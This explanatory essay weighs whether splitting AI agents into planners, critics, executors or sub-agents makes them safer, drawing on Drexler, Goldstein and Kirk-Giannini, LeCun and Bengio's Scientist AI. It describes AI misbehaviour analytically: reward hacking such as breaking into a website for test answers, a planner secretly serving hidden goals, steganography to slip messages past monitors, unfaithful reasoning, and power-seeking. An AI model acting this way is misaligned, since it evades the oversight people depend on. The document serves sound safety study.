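# One Model or Several: How the Architecture of Goal-Directed AI Systems Bears on Safety

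## What goal-directed AI systems are made of

A goal-directed AI system takes an objective, usually a request in ordinary language, and works out and performs the steps that should achieve it. A single model can hold the objective, plan and act, or several models can divide the work. Even when both kinds of system pursue the same goal equally well, the difference may matter a good deal for safety if the division of work determines what people can inspect and interrupt, or it may be an implementation detail if only the behaviour of the whole system counts. Weighing these possibilities requires knowing what the parts are.

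### Models, tools and scaffolds

Most of the systems discussed in current debates about agents are built around a large language model. A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of connected simple processing units. Training on very large amounts of text adjusts the strengths of the connections, called "weights". The trained network takes in text and produces more text, but it cannot look up a fare or pay for a room on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, therefore distinguishes models from systems. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

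A loop turns the model into an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the outcome and repeating. To act, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool, such as a flight search, and gives its inputs. An ordinary program reads this text, runs the search and places the result in the model's next input. The model only writes the request, which other software may carry out or refuse.

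That other software is called the scaffold, though usage varies. Reid and colleagues call the program that runs the loop a "harness" and use "scaffold" for the additional tools and modules. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for whatever constructs the agent before the first prompt and "harness" for what runs afterwards. The distinction rarely matters for safety, so "scaffold" can refer to all the ordinary software that passes text to a model, stores its memory and carries out its tool calls.

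The model acts only on what is in its context window, the limited stretch of text that it can take in at once. The window holds the request, the instructions, the earlier steps and the results of tool calls. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a teaching exercise in which taking apart a working agent showed that every significant design choice, including which tools to offer, was a choice about context. Two copies of the same model can do different jobs if they have different text in their context windows, so a developer can divide one agent into several without training a second model.

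### Four functions of an agent

*Decomposing Agency* (owencb, 2024), an essay on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four things that any effective agent needs in some form and illustrates them with a person making tea. The first is a goal, which here is the cup of tea. The second is implementation capacity, the ability to act in the world, which the person's hands and legs provide. The third is situational awareness, an understanding of the world that bears on the goal, such as knowing where the kettle is. The fourth is planning capacity, the ability to choose actions that further the goal given what the agent knows and can do, such as going downstairs and putting the kettle on.

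A human being has all four components, but people often borrow some of them from others. Someone who consults a coach describes their situation and gets help with planning, but supplies the goal, the situational awareness and the power to act themselves. A management consultant who already knows the business provides situational awareness as well as a plan. When an employee builds a website to a brief, the employer has chosen the task for reasons the employee may not fully know, and the employee contributes local knowledge, solves the problems that come up and does the work. A doctor who treats a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal.

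*Decomposing Agency* treats planning capacity as a function that takes a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a description of an action that would serve the goal. Under this definition, a planner doesn't need a goal of its own. Google Maps already fits the definition for the narrow task of finding routes. The essay acknowledges that strong, general planning capacity may be difficult to build without accidentally including some goal-directed tendency, which could then distort the plans. It offers a vocabulary for separating planning from goals, but no evidence that the separation works. One of its authors wrote about a year later that the essay raises far more questions than it resolves and is most helpful as a background model.

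*Agentic Design Patterns* (Dao, Lam and colleagues, 2026) instead divides an agent into subsystems for reasoning, perception, action, learning and, optionally, communication with other agents. It puts planning in the same subsystem as the world model, the information used to predict the results of actions, and has no separate subsystem for the goal. It includes learning, which the four-part scheme leaves out and which matters when a system keeps changing after people have inspected it. The four-part scheme has one clear advantage for safety, because designers who use it must say where the goal is and where the power to act is.

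### Three levels of architecture

A system's architecture is how its functions are divided among parts and how those parts connect. People use the word at three levels, and a claim that is true at one level can be false at another.

Inside a network, "architecture" usually refers to the arrangement of layers. Most current models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to help pick out the relevant parts of their input. Engineers choose the arrangement, but training determines what the layers do. The design therefore doesn't show whether the four functions sit in the network in what *Decomposing Agency* calls "some intertwined mess" or whether training has produced something like a distinct planner.

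In the program surrounding the model, the architecture is the scaffold, and people do write its connections by hand. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, cites SWE-agent, whose designers wrote special commands for navigating code and found that this choice affected the agent's performance. The scaffold may also change how the agent behaves. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), a model's answers to questions are a weak basis for predicting what an agent built around it will do, because the inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing can all differ. A safety test of the model alone may therefore miss the scaffold's effects.

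The third level is the group of agents. A multi-agent system has several model instances with separate contexts or roles that work towards a common goal. Reid and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any agents that can affect what the others do or know. They report from consultations with industry that firms still rarely connected agents deliberately in mid-2026, with coding as the main exception.

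The second and third levels overlap in practice. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* documents OpenDev, a coding agent in which the main agent and all its sub-agents are instances of one software class, and the main agent starts a sub-agent through a tool call. Two agents can therefore run on the same model and differ only in their contexts and permissions. This separation prevents some harms, since a sub-agent without a payment tool cannot pay, but it gives little protection against a flaw in the shared model, which Reid and colleagues warn recurs in every instance.

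### One trip in three builds

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) defines agentic planning as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. One of his standard examples, planning and then taking a trip, can also show what difference architecture makes. Suppose a user wants three nights in Lisbon for a conference, in a hotel within walking distance of the venue, for less than 900 euros in total.

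In build A, one model does everything, which makes it a unitary agent. It searches for flights, finds a fare of 310 euros, searches for hotels, compares a few and books. It may write out a full itinerary first, or it may choose each step only after seeing the result of the last, so that no complete plan exists as text. The scaffold can still provide safeguards by capping the number of steps and waiting for the user's consent before any payment. The user then sees a request to pay an airline 310 euros, perhaps before the model has found a hotel.

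Build B divides the work into successive stages. A planner, which can search but cannot pay, writes a plan with a flight, a hotel and a maximum price for each. The plan is then approved by a person or by a critic, a separate model instance used only to judge it, and an executor makes the bookings. This resembles what the researcher Eric Drexler calls open agency. It also follows an old rule of human organisations that whoever initiates a consequential action should not also approve it. Reid and colleagues recommend extending this rule to AI agents. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, would class build B as a workflow because code fixes the path. It reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. Build B as a whole could still meet Carlsmith's definition because it also executes its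 plans, but the planner alone might not, since the definition excludes systems that only generate plans.

Build B runs into difficulty when circumstances change after approval. If the fare rises to 340 euros and exceeds the maximum, the executor can stop and send the decision back, which takes time and may lose the seat. It can also choose another flight, but then it is planning, and nobody has approved its plan. How well the build keeps planning separate from execution depends on how narrowly the scaffold restricts the executor.

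In build C, an orchestrator divides the request at run time and gives the pieces to sub-agents for flights, hotels and the budget. Anthropic describes this pattern as suited to tasks whose subtasks nobody can predict. The flight and hotel sub-agents can each make their own bookings. The flight sub-agent buys the non-refundable fare of 310 euros. Meanwhile, the hotel sub-agent finds that the conference has filled the cheaper hotels nearby and books a room for 640 euros. The budget sub-agent reports the total of 950 euros after both payments have gone through. Each sub-agent did its task, but the trip still exceeded the user's limit. A designer could let only the orchestrator pay, which would make build C more like build A, or require approval of the combined plan, which would make it more like build B.

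| | A: one model | B: planner, approval, executor | C: orchestrator and sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | The whole request, in one context | The whole request with the planner; the approved plan with the executor | The whole request with the orchestrator; a fragment with each sub-agent |
| The plan | In the model's reasoning, written out or not | In one document, complete before any purchase | Spread over the assignments and each sub-agent's own steps |
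| The power to act | With the one model, through its tools | With the executor only | With the flight and hotel sub-agents |
| What a person can read | One transcript | The plan beforehand, then the executor's log | Several transcripts and the messages between them |
| Where a person can stop it | At any tool call where the scaffold waits | At the approval, or at a later tool call | At the orchestrator or at each sub-agent |

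Commercial versions of build C may include agents from different companies. The trade outlet Cloud Wars reported a scenario that Google drew up for its Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user's agent receives dates and a budget and then deals with the agents of airlines and hotels. Those agents serve other firms, so the agents no longer share a goal as they do in build C. According to the protocol's site, AP2, the protocol is needed because existing payment systems assume that a human is acting directly and lack a secure way to check an agent's authority to transact. An agent's power to act therefore also depends on institutions outside all three builds.

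### Controllability and interpretability

Controllability is how reliably people can set, change, limit or stop what a system pursues. If the user writes "spend no more than 900 euros" in the request, the limit depends on whether the models follow that instruction. If the scaffold can pay only with a prepaid card holding 900 euros, the limit holds whatever the models write, and Build C's payment for the second booking would have failed.

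The builds rank differently when the user changes the goal midway. If the user decides to go by train, build A needs one new message in one context, and build B needs a new plan and a new approval. In build C, the orchestrator has to pass the change on, and a flight sub-agent that receives it late may already have bought the ticket. Having more parts gives people more places to intervene, but it also means an intervention has to reach more of the system's parts.

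Interpretability is how well people can find out what a system is planning and why, from its text or its internal activity. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the word in terms of a model's inner workings, but the plans and messages of a divided system are also evidence. A user who wants to know why the system chose a hotel may find a reason in build B's plan or in the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Neither text proves that the network arrived at the choice in that way, so researchers have to examine the numbers inside the network to check. In build C, the reason for the whole itinerary may not appear in any single transcript, and Reid and colleagues point out that the volume of actions and messages to review grows with the number of agents.

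A system can have either property without the other. A person can reject build B's plan without knowing why the planner chose it. Build A's transcript may be clear, but a user who first reads it after the payment is too late to stop it.

Four kinds of evidence bear on how much these differences matter. An argument can identify a possible danger or benefit, but not how likely or large it is. Proofs are more certain, but they apply only to systems that meet their assumptions. Experiments measure particular models on particular tasks, and they isolate the effect of architecture only if other conditions are equal. For example, a matched budget allows both systems the same amount of a resource such as text or computing time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that performance in tests does not reliably predict performance in use. Incident reports show that a failure can happen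 in use, but they seldom show how often it happens or whether a different architecture would have prevented it.

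## The case for dividing planning and action among several systems

Build B, with its separate planner, approval and executor, is a small version of Eric Drexler's open agency model. Drexler argues that highly capable AI could take the form of several systems with different roles, rather than the single, powerful agent described in much writing on AI risk. People could assign large tasks to these systems and direct them much as they direct an organisation.

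### How an open agency works

People start the process by writing a goal as a prompt, the text that a generative model takes as input. Several models respond with many different plans, most of which the system discards. Independent critics compare the plans and help select one. Agents with narrow assignments then carry out the selected plan in small steps, within a schedule and a budget. Other independent mechanisms monitor the results, which lead to a revised plan.

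For the Lisbon trip, the planning models might produce twenty itineraries, some by air and some by rail. One critic could check each total against the 900-euro budget, and another could check the walk from the hotel to the venue. A booking agent would receive the selected itinerary and permission to make only those reservations. Drexler mentions travel planning and observes that people often use AI in this way already. More ambitiously, he claims that the pattern scales up to work such as building a factory or developing a drug.

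He sees four advantages over a unitary agent. The first is corrigibility, the ease with which people can correct a system or change its goals. A planning model receives a new goal in its next prompt, whereas a goal-driven agent may defend its goal against change. The second is interpretability, because a planning model has to output its plan, while a unitary agent's plan may stay in its internal activity. The third is less danger of power seeking, because each task has limits on time and money. An open-ended goal can give an agent a reason to gather power in secret. The fourth is that people can keep adjusting alignment, the match between what a system pursues and what people intend. With a dominant unitary agent, they might have only one chance to get the goal right.

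These contrasts compare a well-run agency with a poorly constrained agent. Build A also receives its goal in a prompt, and its scaffold can impose a budget and a deadline. The interpretability advantage would be harder for build A to match, because build B cannot work unless the planner gives the executor a plan it can use. Drexler adds that people may also be able to read such a plan, "with caveats", and that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. The corrigibility advantage depends on the planner having no goal that persists when the prompt changes.

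Drexler accepts that unitary agents may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks such as board games and driving, which require fast decisions. A car can't wait for a panel of critics to review every turn of the wheel. He thinks open agencies suit work that needs several skills over a long period. He argues that merging the planning, execution and auditing of such work into one opaque process would have significant drawbacks and only seem simpler, though he offers no measurements. He also stresses that his framework describes roles, and that one highly capable model could fill all of them. Dividing the work therefore doesn't require weaker models, but it also doesn't ensure that the parts fail in different ways.

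Séb Krier, a specialist in AI governance, restated the case in 2026 in terms of institutional design. His main concern is reward hacking, in which an agent completes a task in a way its designers didn't want. He proposes many model instances with strict rules about which can communicate and in what form. To get help with cheating, an agent would have to persuade another agent through a narrow channel, and a randomly assigned critic could review the message first. Designers could also add a checker or tighten a permission quickly, whereas removing a bad habit from a model requires more training.

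One of Krier's examples is an agent that breaks into a website to get the answers to a test. A separate verifier could reject any solution whose record shows that the agent took it from the site, but by then the break-in would already have happened. Preventing the break-in requires limiting network access, which would protect build A equally well. Some of the safety that Krier attributes to systems of many agents therefore comes from restrictions in the scaffold, which a designer can impose without dividing the agent.

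### Goals and plans stored as text

Another argument concerns where a system keeps its goals. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini define a language agent as a language model and a set of files that hold its beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary sentences. A program passes relevant sentences to the model, prompts it for a plan and stores the answer. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town of such agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One character woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading the other residents to vote for him.

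Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design eases three difficulties of alignment. One is reward misspecification, which occurs when the score that guides training fails to capture what the designers want. Popov and colleagues, for example, tried to teach a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding the height of the red brick's underside, but the system learned to flip the red brick over. The user of a language agent would instead write "put the red brick on the blue one". The model already has enough common sense to rule out flipping the brick, so nobody has to invent a score for the task.

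Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that fits its training but departs from the intended goal in new conditions. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open chests with keys in an environment with many chests and few keys. Tests in an environment with few chests and many keys showed that the agents had also learned the goal of collecting keys. A language agent that knows what the keys are for can work out that spare keys are useless. If an object's colour and shape have always gone together in the agent's experience, a user can still tell it which one matters.

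The remaining difficulty is uninterpretability. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that a language agent's text files may do little to explain the network itself, but they argue that anyone who reads the files can find the agent's goal and its plan for reaching it. They compare this to the way people understand each other by referring to beliefs and desires, without examining neurons.

They also estimate how much this could reduce the risk. Carlsmith had put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 10%, given that someone builds artificial general intelligence. This was the product of four probabilities:

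- 40% that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that perform similarly
- 65% that some systems then meet inputs that cause them to seek power
- 40% that this power seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity
- 95% that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that language agents might reduce both 40% figures to 4% and halve the 65%, which would bring the total to about 0.05%. Milder reductions would bring it to 1.9%.

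All of these reductions depend on the assumption that the written goals and plans govern what the system does. Suppose this assumption has an even chance of being true, and that Carlsmith's estimate applies if it is false. The overall risk is then at least about 5%, half his estimate, however small the risk would be if the assumption were true.

Storing a goal as text makes it easier to state, but may not remove the difficulties with training. Developers use rewards to train the language model inside the agent, so a badly chosen reward can still affect how the model interprets instructions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves cite InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, which explained how to steal without getting caught. Its developers wanted it to give helpful answers to harmless questions, but it seemed to have learned to be helpful regardless of harm.

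Moreover, a language agent needs only one model. The argument supports keeping goals and plans outside the network, which build A can also do. After AutoGPT, an early language agent, appeared in March 2023, advocates of "safety-first cognitive architectures" proposed a more thorough division that would separate choosing a plan from executing it, keep memory outside the model, and break reasoning into smaller steps that people or programs could check. By these standards, agents like AutoGPT did fairly well on memory, which they stored in databases. But they barely separated planning from execution, because both happened in one continuous loop and single model instances were solely responsible for major parts of it. Some systems let users insist on approving every action, but not the smaller steps within a single model instance.

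*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) notes that the loop was still common in 2026. A critic can reject a whole plan only under what the paper calls explicit planning, in which the system sets out a plan of several steps before executing it. The paper also reports that current frameworks usually lack a layer that monitors the full run and can intervene, a role that Drexler assigns to independent mechanisms.

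### Separating prediction from action

Open agencies divide the work by stages, but in 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed dividing it by function within a single agent. A world model predicts the results of possible actions, a cost module scores how bad those results would be, and an actor looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. On the Lisbon trip, the actor might propose booking the flight first. The world model would predict that the cheap hotels could fill up in the meantime, and the cost module would penalise the likely overspend.

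This design is appealing for safety because the goal is in a known place, the cost module, which designers could in principle inspect, or replace without retraining the world model. But the modules still form one agent that acts to reduce its cost, so a badly specified cost could lead to the same problems as a badly specified reward.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded a company, AMI, to build such world models. The company aims to build systems that have persistent memory, can plan and are "controllable and safe", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. AMI had raised $1.03 billion by March 2026, but LeCun gave no definite date for its first world model. Its approach builds on a method for learning to predict that he introduced in 2022, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs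 raises $1 billion funding*, and its chief executive warned that the work starts with fundamental research. In July, LeCun told a conference why he considers large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Controllability was therefore still an aim, with no published tests to support it.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, would remove the actor altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two components. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data and weights them by how well they fit and how simple they are. An inference machine uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. It keeps no memory between questions, unlike the systems AMI intends to build.

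Their reasoning starts from three "pillars of agency": intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). They claim that an AI must have all three to pose the dangers of loss of control. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only available action would be answering questions. Goal-directedness here means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A program trained only to classify images as accurately as possible has no such preference, but it would have one if its designers arbitrarily gave one class twice the weight.

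Human writing is full of goals, and a system that learns to imitate it may pick up those goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, therefore want to label most text as a record that somebody said something. For instance, *AI Safety* (2026) explains that a company's statement that its product is safe would count as evidence that the company made the statement. The system, now called the Predictor, has to estimate separately, from all the evidence, whether the product is safe.

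The Predictor could also supervise an agent. If the agent proposed to install a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the likely consequences, and ordinary code would block the patch if the estimated harm was too great. The 2026 design measures harm in log-odds, a scale on which doubling the odds adds about 0.69. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% and the code withholds any answer that adds 1 or more. It would withhold an answer that raised the chance to 1%, which would add about 2.3, but allow one that doubled the odds. Ten answers that each doubled the odds would raise the chance of harm to about 50%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that acceptable steps can add up in this way and require a separate limit for the whole run.

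By mid-2026 Scientist AI had an organisation and a formal safety argument behind it. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported the June 2025 launch of LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit for developing the idea. The 2026 paper lists requirements for labelling text but gives no finished algorithm for doing it. The full version of Scientist AI also needs training from scratch. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most attempts at safety by design either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from how leading models are normally trained. The 2025 plan's nearer step is to adapt an existing model into a guardrail, which would have weaker safety assurances.

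### Motives of the planner's own

Open agencies and language agents both need a planner that serves whatever goal it is given, but *Decomposing Agency* acknowledged that a strong planner may have motives of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future model, "GPT-10", that has unexpectedly developed goals. If asked to organise a Valentine's Day party, it might write a plan that secretly serves those goals.

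Proponents of this division argue that the planning model would not know that its answers steer an agent, so it would have no reason to mislead. Its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term scheme only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. A weaker model such as GPT-4 could also grade every plan for danger.

The claim about the model's ignorance is less plausible now. Agents commonly receive a list of tools in their context, and TIME described in 2025 how developers reward models for taking the series of actions that solves a problem. The claim about memory is also weaker than it looks. A model with a lasting preference could favour the same result each time it ran, without notes, because the preference would be in its weights. Krier adds the possibility of steganography, which means hiding messages in innocent-looking text.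 Grading by another model remains useful as long as the grader can recognise the danger.

Scientist AI is designed to prevent such motives from forming. Its training would be "consequence-invariant", which means it would never reward or select a Predictor for what happened after people used its answers. The Predictor would learn from a fixed collection of data. It could forecast that an answer would cause panic, for example, but training would give it no reason to cause or prevent the panic.

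Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The proof groups all possible Predictors by their training loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. After training, no group's dangerous share can exceed C × R, so neither can the average over the groups. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

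The difficulty is that no one can compute R or C directly in practice. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and few Predictors with a given loss would make exactly those errors. C should be small because training contains no signal that points towards harm. Searching for dangerous Predictors could refute a claim that R is small, but a failed search wouldn't prove it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions, and judging that claim therefore depends more on the conditions than on the theorem.

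The hardest case is an accidental "inner optimiser", a goal-seeking process inside the network that nobody rewarded. Bengio and colleagues respond that such a process would have to appear in the system's written explanations or sustain a rare pattern of coordinated errors. They concede that the network could hold beliefs that never appear in those explanations. A Predictor also has to represent goals and plans to forecast what people will do. If training often turned those representations into a working planner with aims of its own, C might be large even without a reward for harm. The theorem assumes a limit on C, so it cannot rule this out.

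*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a further objection, that a Scientist AI used as a guardrail cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues requires a guardrail at least as capable as the agent it guards. But the critics ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent if a trustworthy system of equal ability exists. One answer is that the guardrail doesn't act and somebody still wants the action. Krier answers that checking work is generally easier than producing it and that a small model can check one narrow component. His answer applies better to checking a budget limit than to checking a plan whose harm would become apparent only after years.

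### One part with the goals and many tools

A system made of several models may still be only one agent. A biologist who uses AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is still one agent with a specialised tool. An orchestrator could likewise set the strategy, check progress and give its sub-agents tasks so small that they hardly need to plan. Nearly all the goal-directed work would then happen in the orchestrator, leaving aside whether the tools could become agents themselves.

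Scientist AI has the same weakness. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and have a scaffold carry out the answers. Bengio and colleagues give this example and propose a second Scientist AI as a guardrail. The 2026 safety argument covers only the Predictor and leaves agents built on top of it for later work. A predictor without goals can thus become part of a goal-directed system, whose safety depends on which questions the scaffold sends and which answers it acts on.

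A defender of division can reply that keeping the goal in one place helps, because people know where to look and what to change. This becomes dangerous mainly when the same part also controls the power to act. Krier accordingly wants no single party to have too much authority. In build C, however, removing the orchestrator's payment tool is not enough, because the orchestrator could tell the flight sub-agent to pay. The prepaid card would still cap spending, because the orchestrator cannot change its limit.

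### Whether written goals drive the model

A system can store the goal "find the cheapest suitable hotel" and still choose a hotel for another reason. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss 2023 experiments in which Turpin and colleagues added hints such as "I think the answer is (B)" to questions. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes produced reasoning that supported the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. If the same happened in an agent, its written plan could appear to pursue the stated goal even though something else had determined the choice.

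Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give this result little weight. They say that language agents wouldn't receive biased prompts, and that they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. But they tested only one model, and agents that read web pages and messages will certainly encounter biased text. A hotel's website, for example, exists to influence which hotel people choose. Experiments are needed to determine whether written reasoning is reliable.

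Drexler has a better but narrower reply. Other components must be able to interpret a plan as actions, so the plan must state what the system will do even if it misstates why. If the approved plan names a hotel and a price, and the executor can book nothing else, the user controls the booking even without knowing what influenced the planner. This protection weakens as plans become longer and their effects harder to judge. A company board that approves a ten-year plan for a factory cannot foresee every result, so it also needs to know whether the planner was pursuing the company's goal.

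### Critics with the same blind spots

Critics are supposed to catch what the planner gets wrong, including any hidden motive. The warning by Reid and colleagues about flaws in a shared model applies to critics too. Suppose that two checkers each miss 10% of faulty plans, and that a plan goes ahead only if both approve it. The share of faulty plans that gets through is

10% × the share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses

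Two checkers that each miss 10% of faulty plans will let through 10 of every 1,000 if their errors are independent, because the second misses 10% of what the first missed. If their errors coincide completely, the second catches nothing that the first missed, and 100 get through. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 50 get through. Adding a third checker with the same miss rate would reduce the number from 10 to 1 if all the errors were independent, but would make no difference if they all coincided.

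Designers can also give two checkers complementary tasks, so that together they catch more faults than they would if their errors were independent. On the Lisbon trip, one could look for overspending and the other for hotels that are too far away. Each would miss many faults, but they would miss different ones. Telling two copies of a model to play different roles may not achieve this if both lack the same information, such as that a fare excludes luggage.

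Errors that the checkers share do more harm when a system generates many plans, as an open agency does. Suppose the planners produce 50 faulty plans, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting past every checker. The chance that at least one passes is about 39%. If shared errors raise the 1% to 10%, that chance is more than 99%. A faulty plan that passes might still lose to a better one. But if the system chooses the plan that looks most impressive, and the fault is what makes it look impressive, the search for good plans also favors plans with faults the checkers miss.

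Drexler calls for diverse and independent critics, and Krier for many different models to avoid correlated errors. Krier compares this with RAID, which combines inexpensive disks so that data survive the failure of one. The comparison depends on disks failing separately. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, so using them together doesn't establish that their errors are independent. Designers would have to measure how often one checker misses the faults that another has missed, for their own models and tasks.

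The guardrails for Scientist AI face the same problem. Under the 2025 proposal, one instance of the system would guard another, but both could share an error. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues illustrate how rare dangerous Predictors would be with the example of a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to make 10,000 harmful errors, 100 for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10 to the power of minus 20,000. They point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure only gives a sense of scale. If a single misconception caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1%.

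## The case that architecture is an implementation detail

In software engineering, an implementation detail is a choice about how a component works that the component's users can ignore. For example, someone who receives a sorted list of names doesn't need to know which sorting method the program used. People who doubt that dividing an AI system makes it safer may call its architecture an implementation detail, but the phrase can stand for three different claims.

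The equivalence claim is that safety depends only on the behaviour of the whole system, so two systems that behave alike are equally safe however their designers divided them. The convergence claim is that any system that pursues goals competently will end up with much the same internal structure, whatever its designer intended. The pressure claim is that designers can separate planning from action, but competition and training will gradually undo the separation. These claims are in tension. The convergence claim implies that structure is important but that designers can't choose it freely, and losing the separation between planning and action would hardly matter if the equivalence claim were true.

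### Equivalence: only behaviour counts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer reasons from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes it will work as its designer intended, so anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. A chess player who expects a computer to avoid losing its rook takes the intentional stance.

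According to Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is just to be reliably predictable from the intentional stance, which means being treated as a rational agent that has them. He excludes a lectern, even though it behaves exactly like an agent that wants to stay where it is, because treating it as an agent adds nothing to what everyone already knew about it. He also denies that agency depends only on the observer. Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone would, he argues, still miss a real pattern, because countless other finger movements and sounds would have placed the same order for 500 shares and had the same effect on the market.

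Builds A and B of the Lisbon trip look alike from this stance. A user who knows the request and the prices can predict that either build will look for a cheap hotel near the venue. The number of models in the build seems as irrelevant to that prediction as which fingers the stockbroker used to dial.

Carlsmith applies a similar standard to agentic planning. A system qualifies if it works enough like one that chooses actions using a model of the world for the same predictions to hold. It doesn't need a particular algorithm or an explicitly stored objective, and it may consist of many interacting systems that are not planners themselves. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, meets the standard, while a thermostat does not. Carlsmith's wider argument is that capable planners with the wrong objectives would have reasons to seek power. If that prediction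 holds for a group of models as a whole, dividing the work among them has not removed the danger.

The same idea applies in law. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a legal paper on agentic AI, criticises a European Commission report for defining agentic AI as a multi-agent system. The paper treats "agentic" as a property of behaviour, which a single language model in a loop of reasoning and tool calls can have. The criticism seems right, since a rule based on the Commission's definition would cover build C but not build A, although both can spend the user's money. But the paper also recommends that regulators concentrate on access controls, data boundaries and permissions, which are part of the scaffold's architecture. So even if behaviour may determine which systems need regulation, regulators still have to set requirements for their architecture.

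The equivalence claim is hard to dispute if "behaviour" means everything a system would do in every possible situation. Two systems that matched to that extent would cause the same harm. But nobody can observe behaviour in every situation, only in a sample. Suppose builds A and B each complete 1,000 test trips without overspending. A system that overspends on 0.3% of trips would still pass all 1,000 tests about one time in 20, and over a million trips it would overspend about 3,000 times. Even this calculation assumes that later trips resemble the tests. The agents that learned to collect keys had also looked reliable until conditions changed.

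Dennett accepts a limit of this kind. Predicting what an alarm clock will do when filled with liquid helium requires going back to the physical stance, because its designer never planned for that. The safety of an AI system is also most in doubt in unfamiliar conditions, and predicting its behaviour there may require knowing how it works.

Another reply, separate from prediction, is that a system's architecture affects what people can do to it. A spring-driven clock and a battery-driven clock may ring at the same time every morning, but removing the battery stops only the second. Inspecting an AI system, editing its goal and withholding a permission likewise depend on how its parts fit together. If build B stores a spending limit in the executor's program, an engineer can read and lower it, but if build A has only learned to be thrifty, there may be no single number to change.

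A defender of equivalence could count these interventions as additional situations and require equivalent systems to respond to them in the same way. This rescues the claim but loses its original point, because removing a battery is an intervention on a part, and comparing how two systems respond to it requires knowing what parts they have.

### Convergence: competence forces the structure

Even Dennett holds that rich behaviour places "a severe constraint on the internal constitution" of a system. He starts with a thermostat so simple that it could also regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it an eye that can spot shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition the device suits fewer other jobs, until its internal organisation reflects its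 surroundings.

Dennett distinguishes this from a stronger claim, that the beliefs and desires observers attribute to people correspond to similarly organised states in the brain. He expects some version of that claim to be correct but warns against treating it as inevitable. His main reason for expecting it is combinatorial explosion. Giving a designed system 10% more inputs tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude, so a brain of limited size must have some compact way of representing the world.

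The researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He tentatively defined an agent-like architecture as one that has a world model and a goal, and searches over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He thought the question was not yet well specified, because neither "agent-like behaviour" nor "agent-like architecture" has an agreed meaning. Part of the project is to find definitions that make the answer yes without making it trivial, as it would be if agent-like behaviour were defined as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce.

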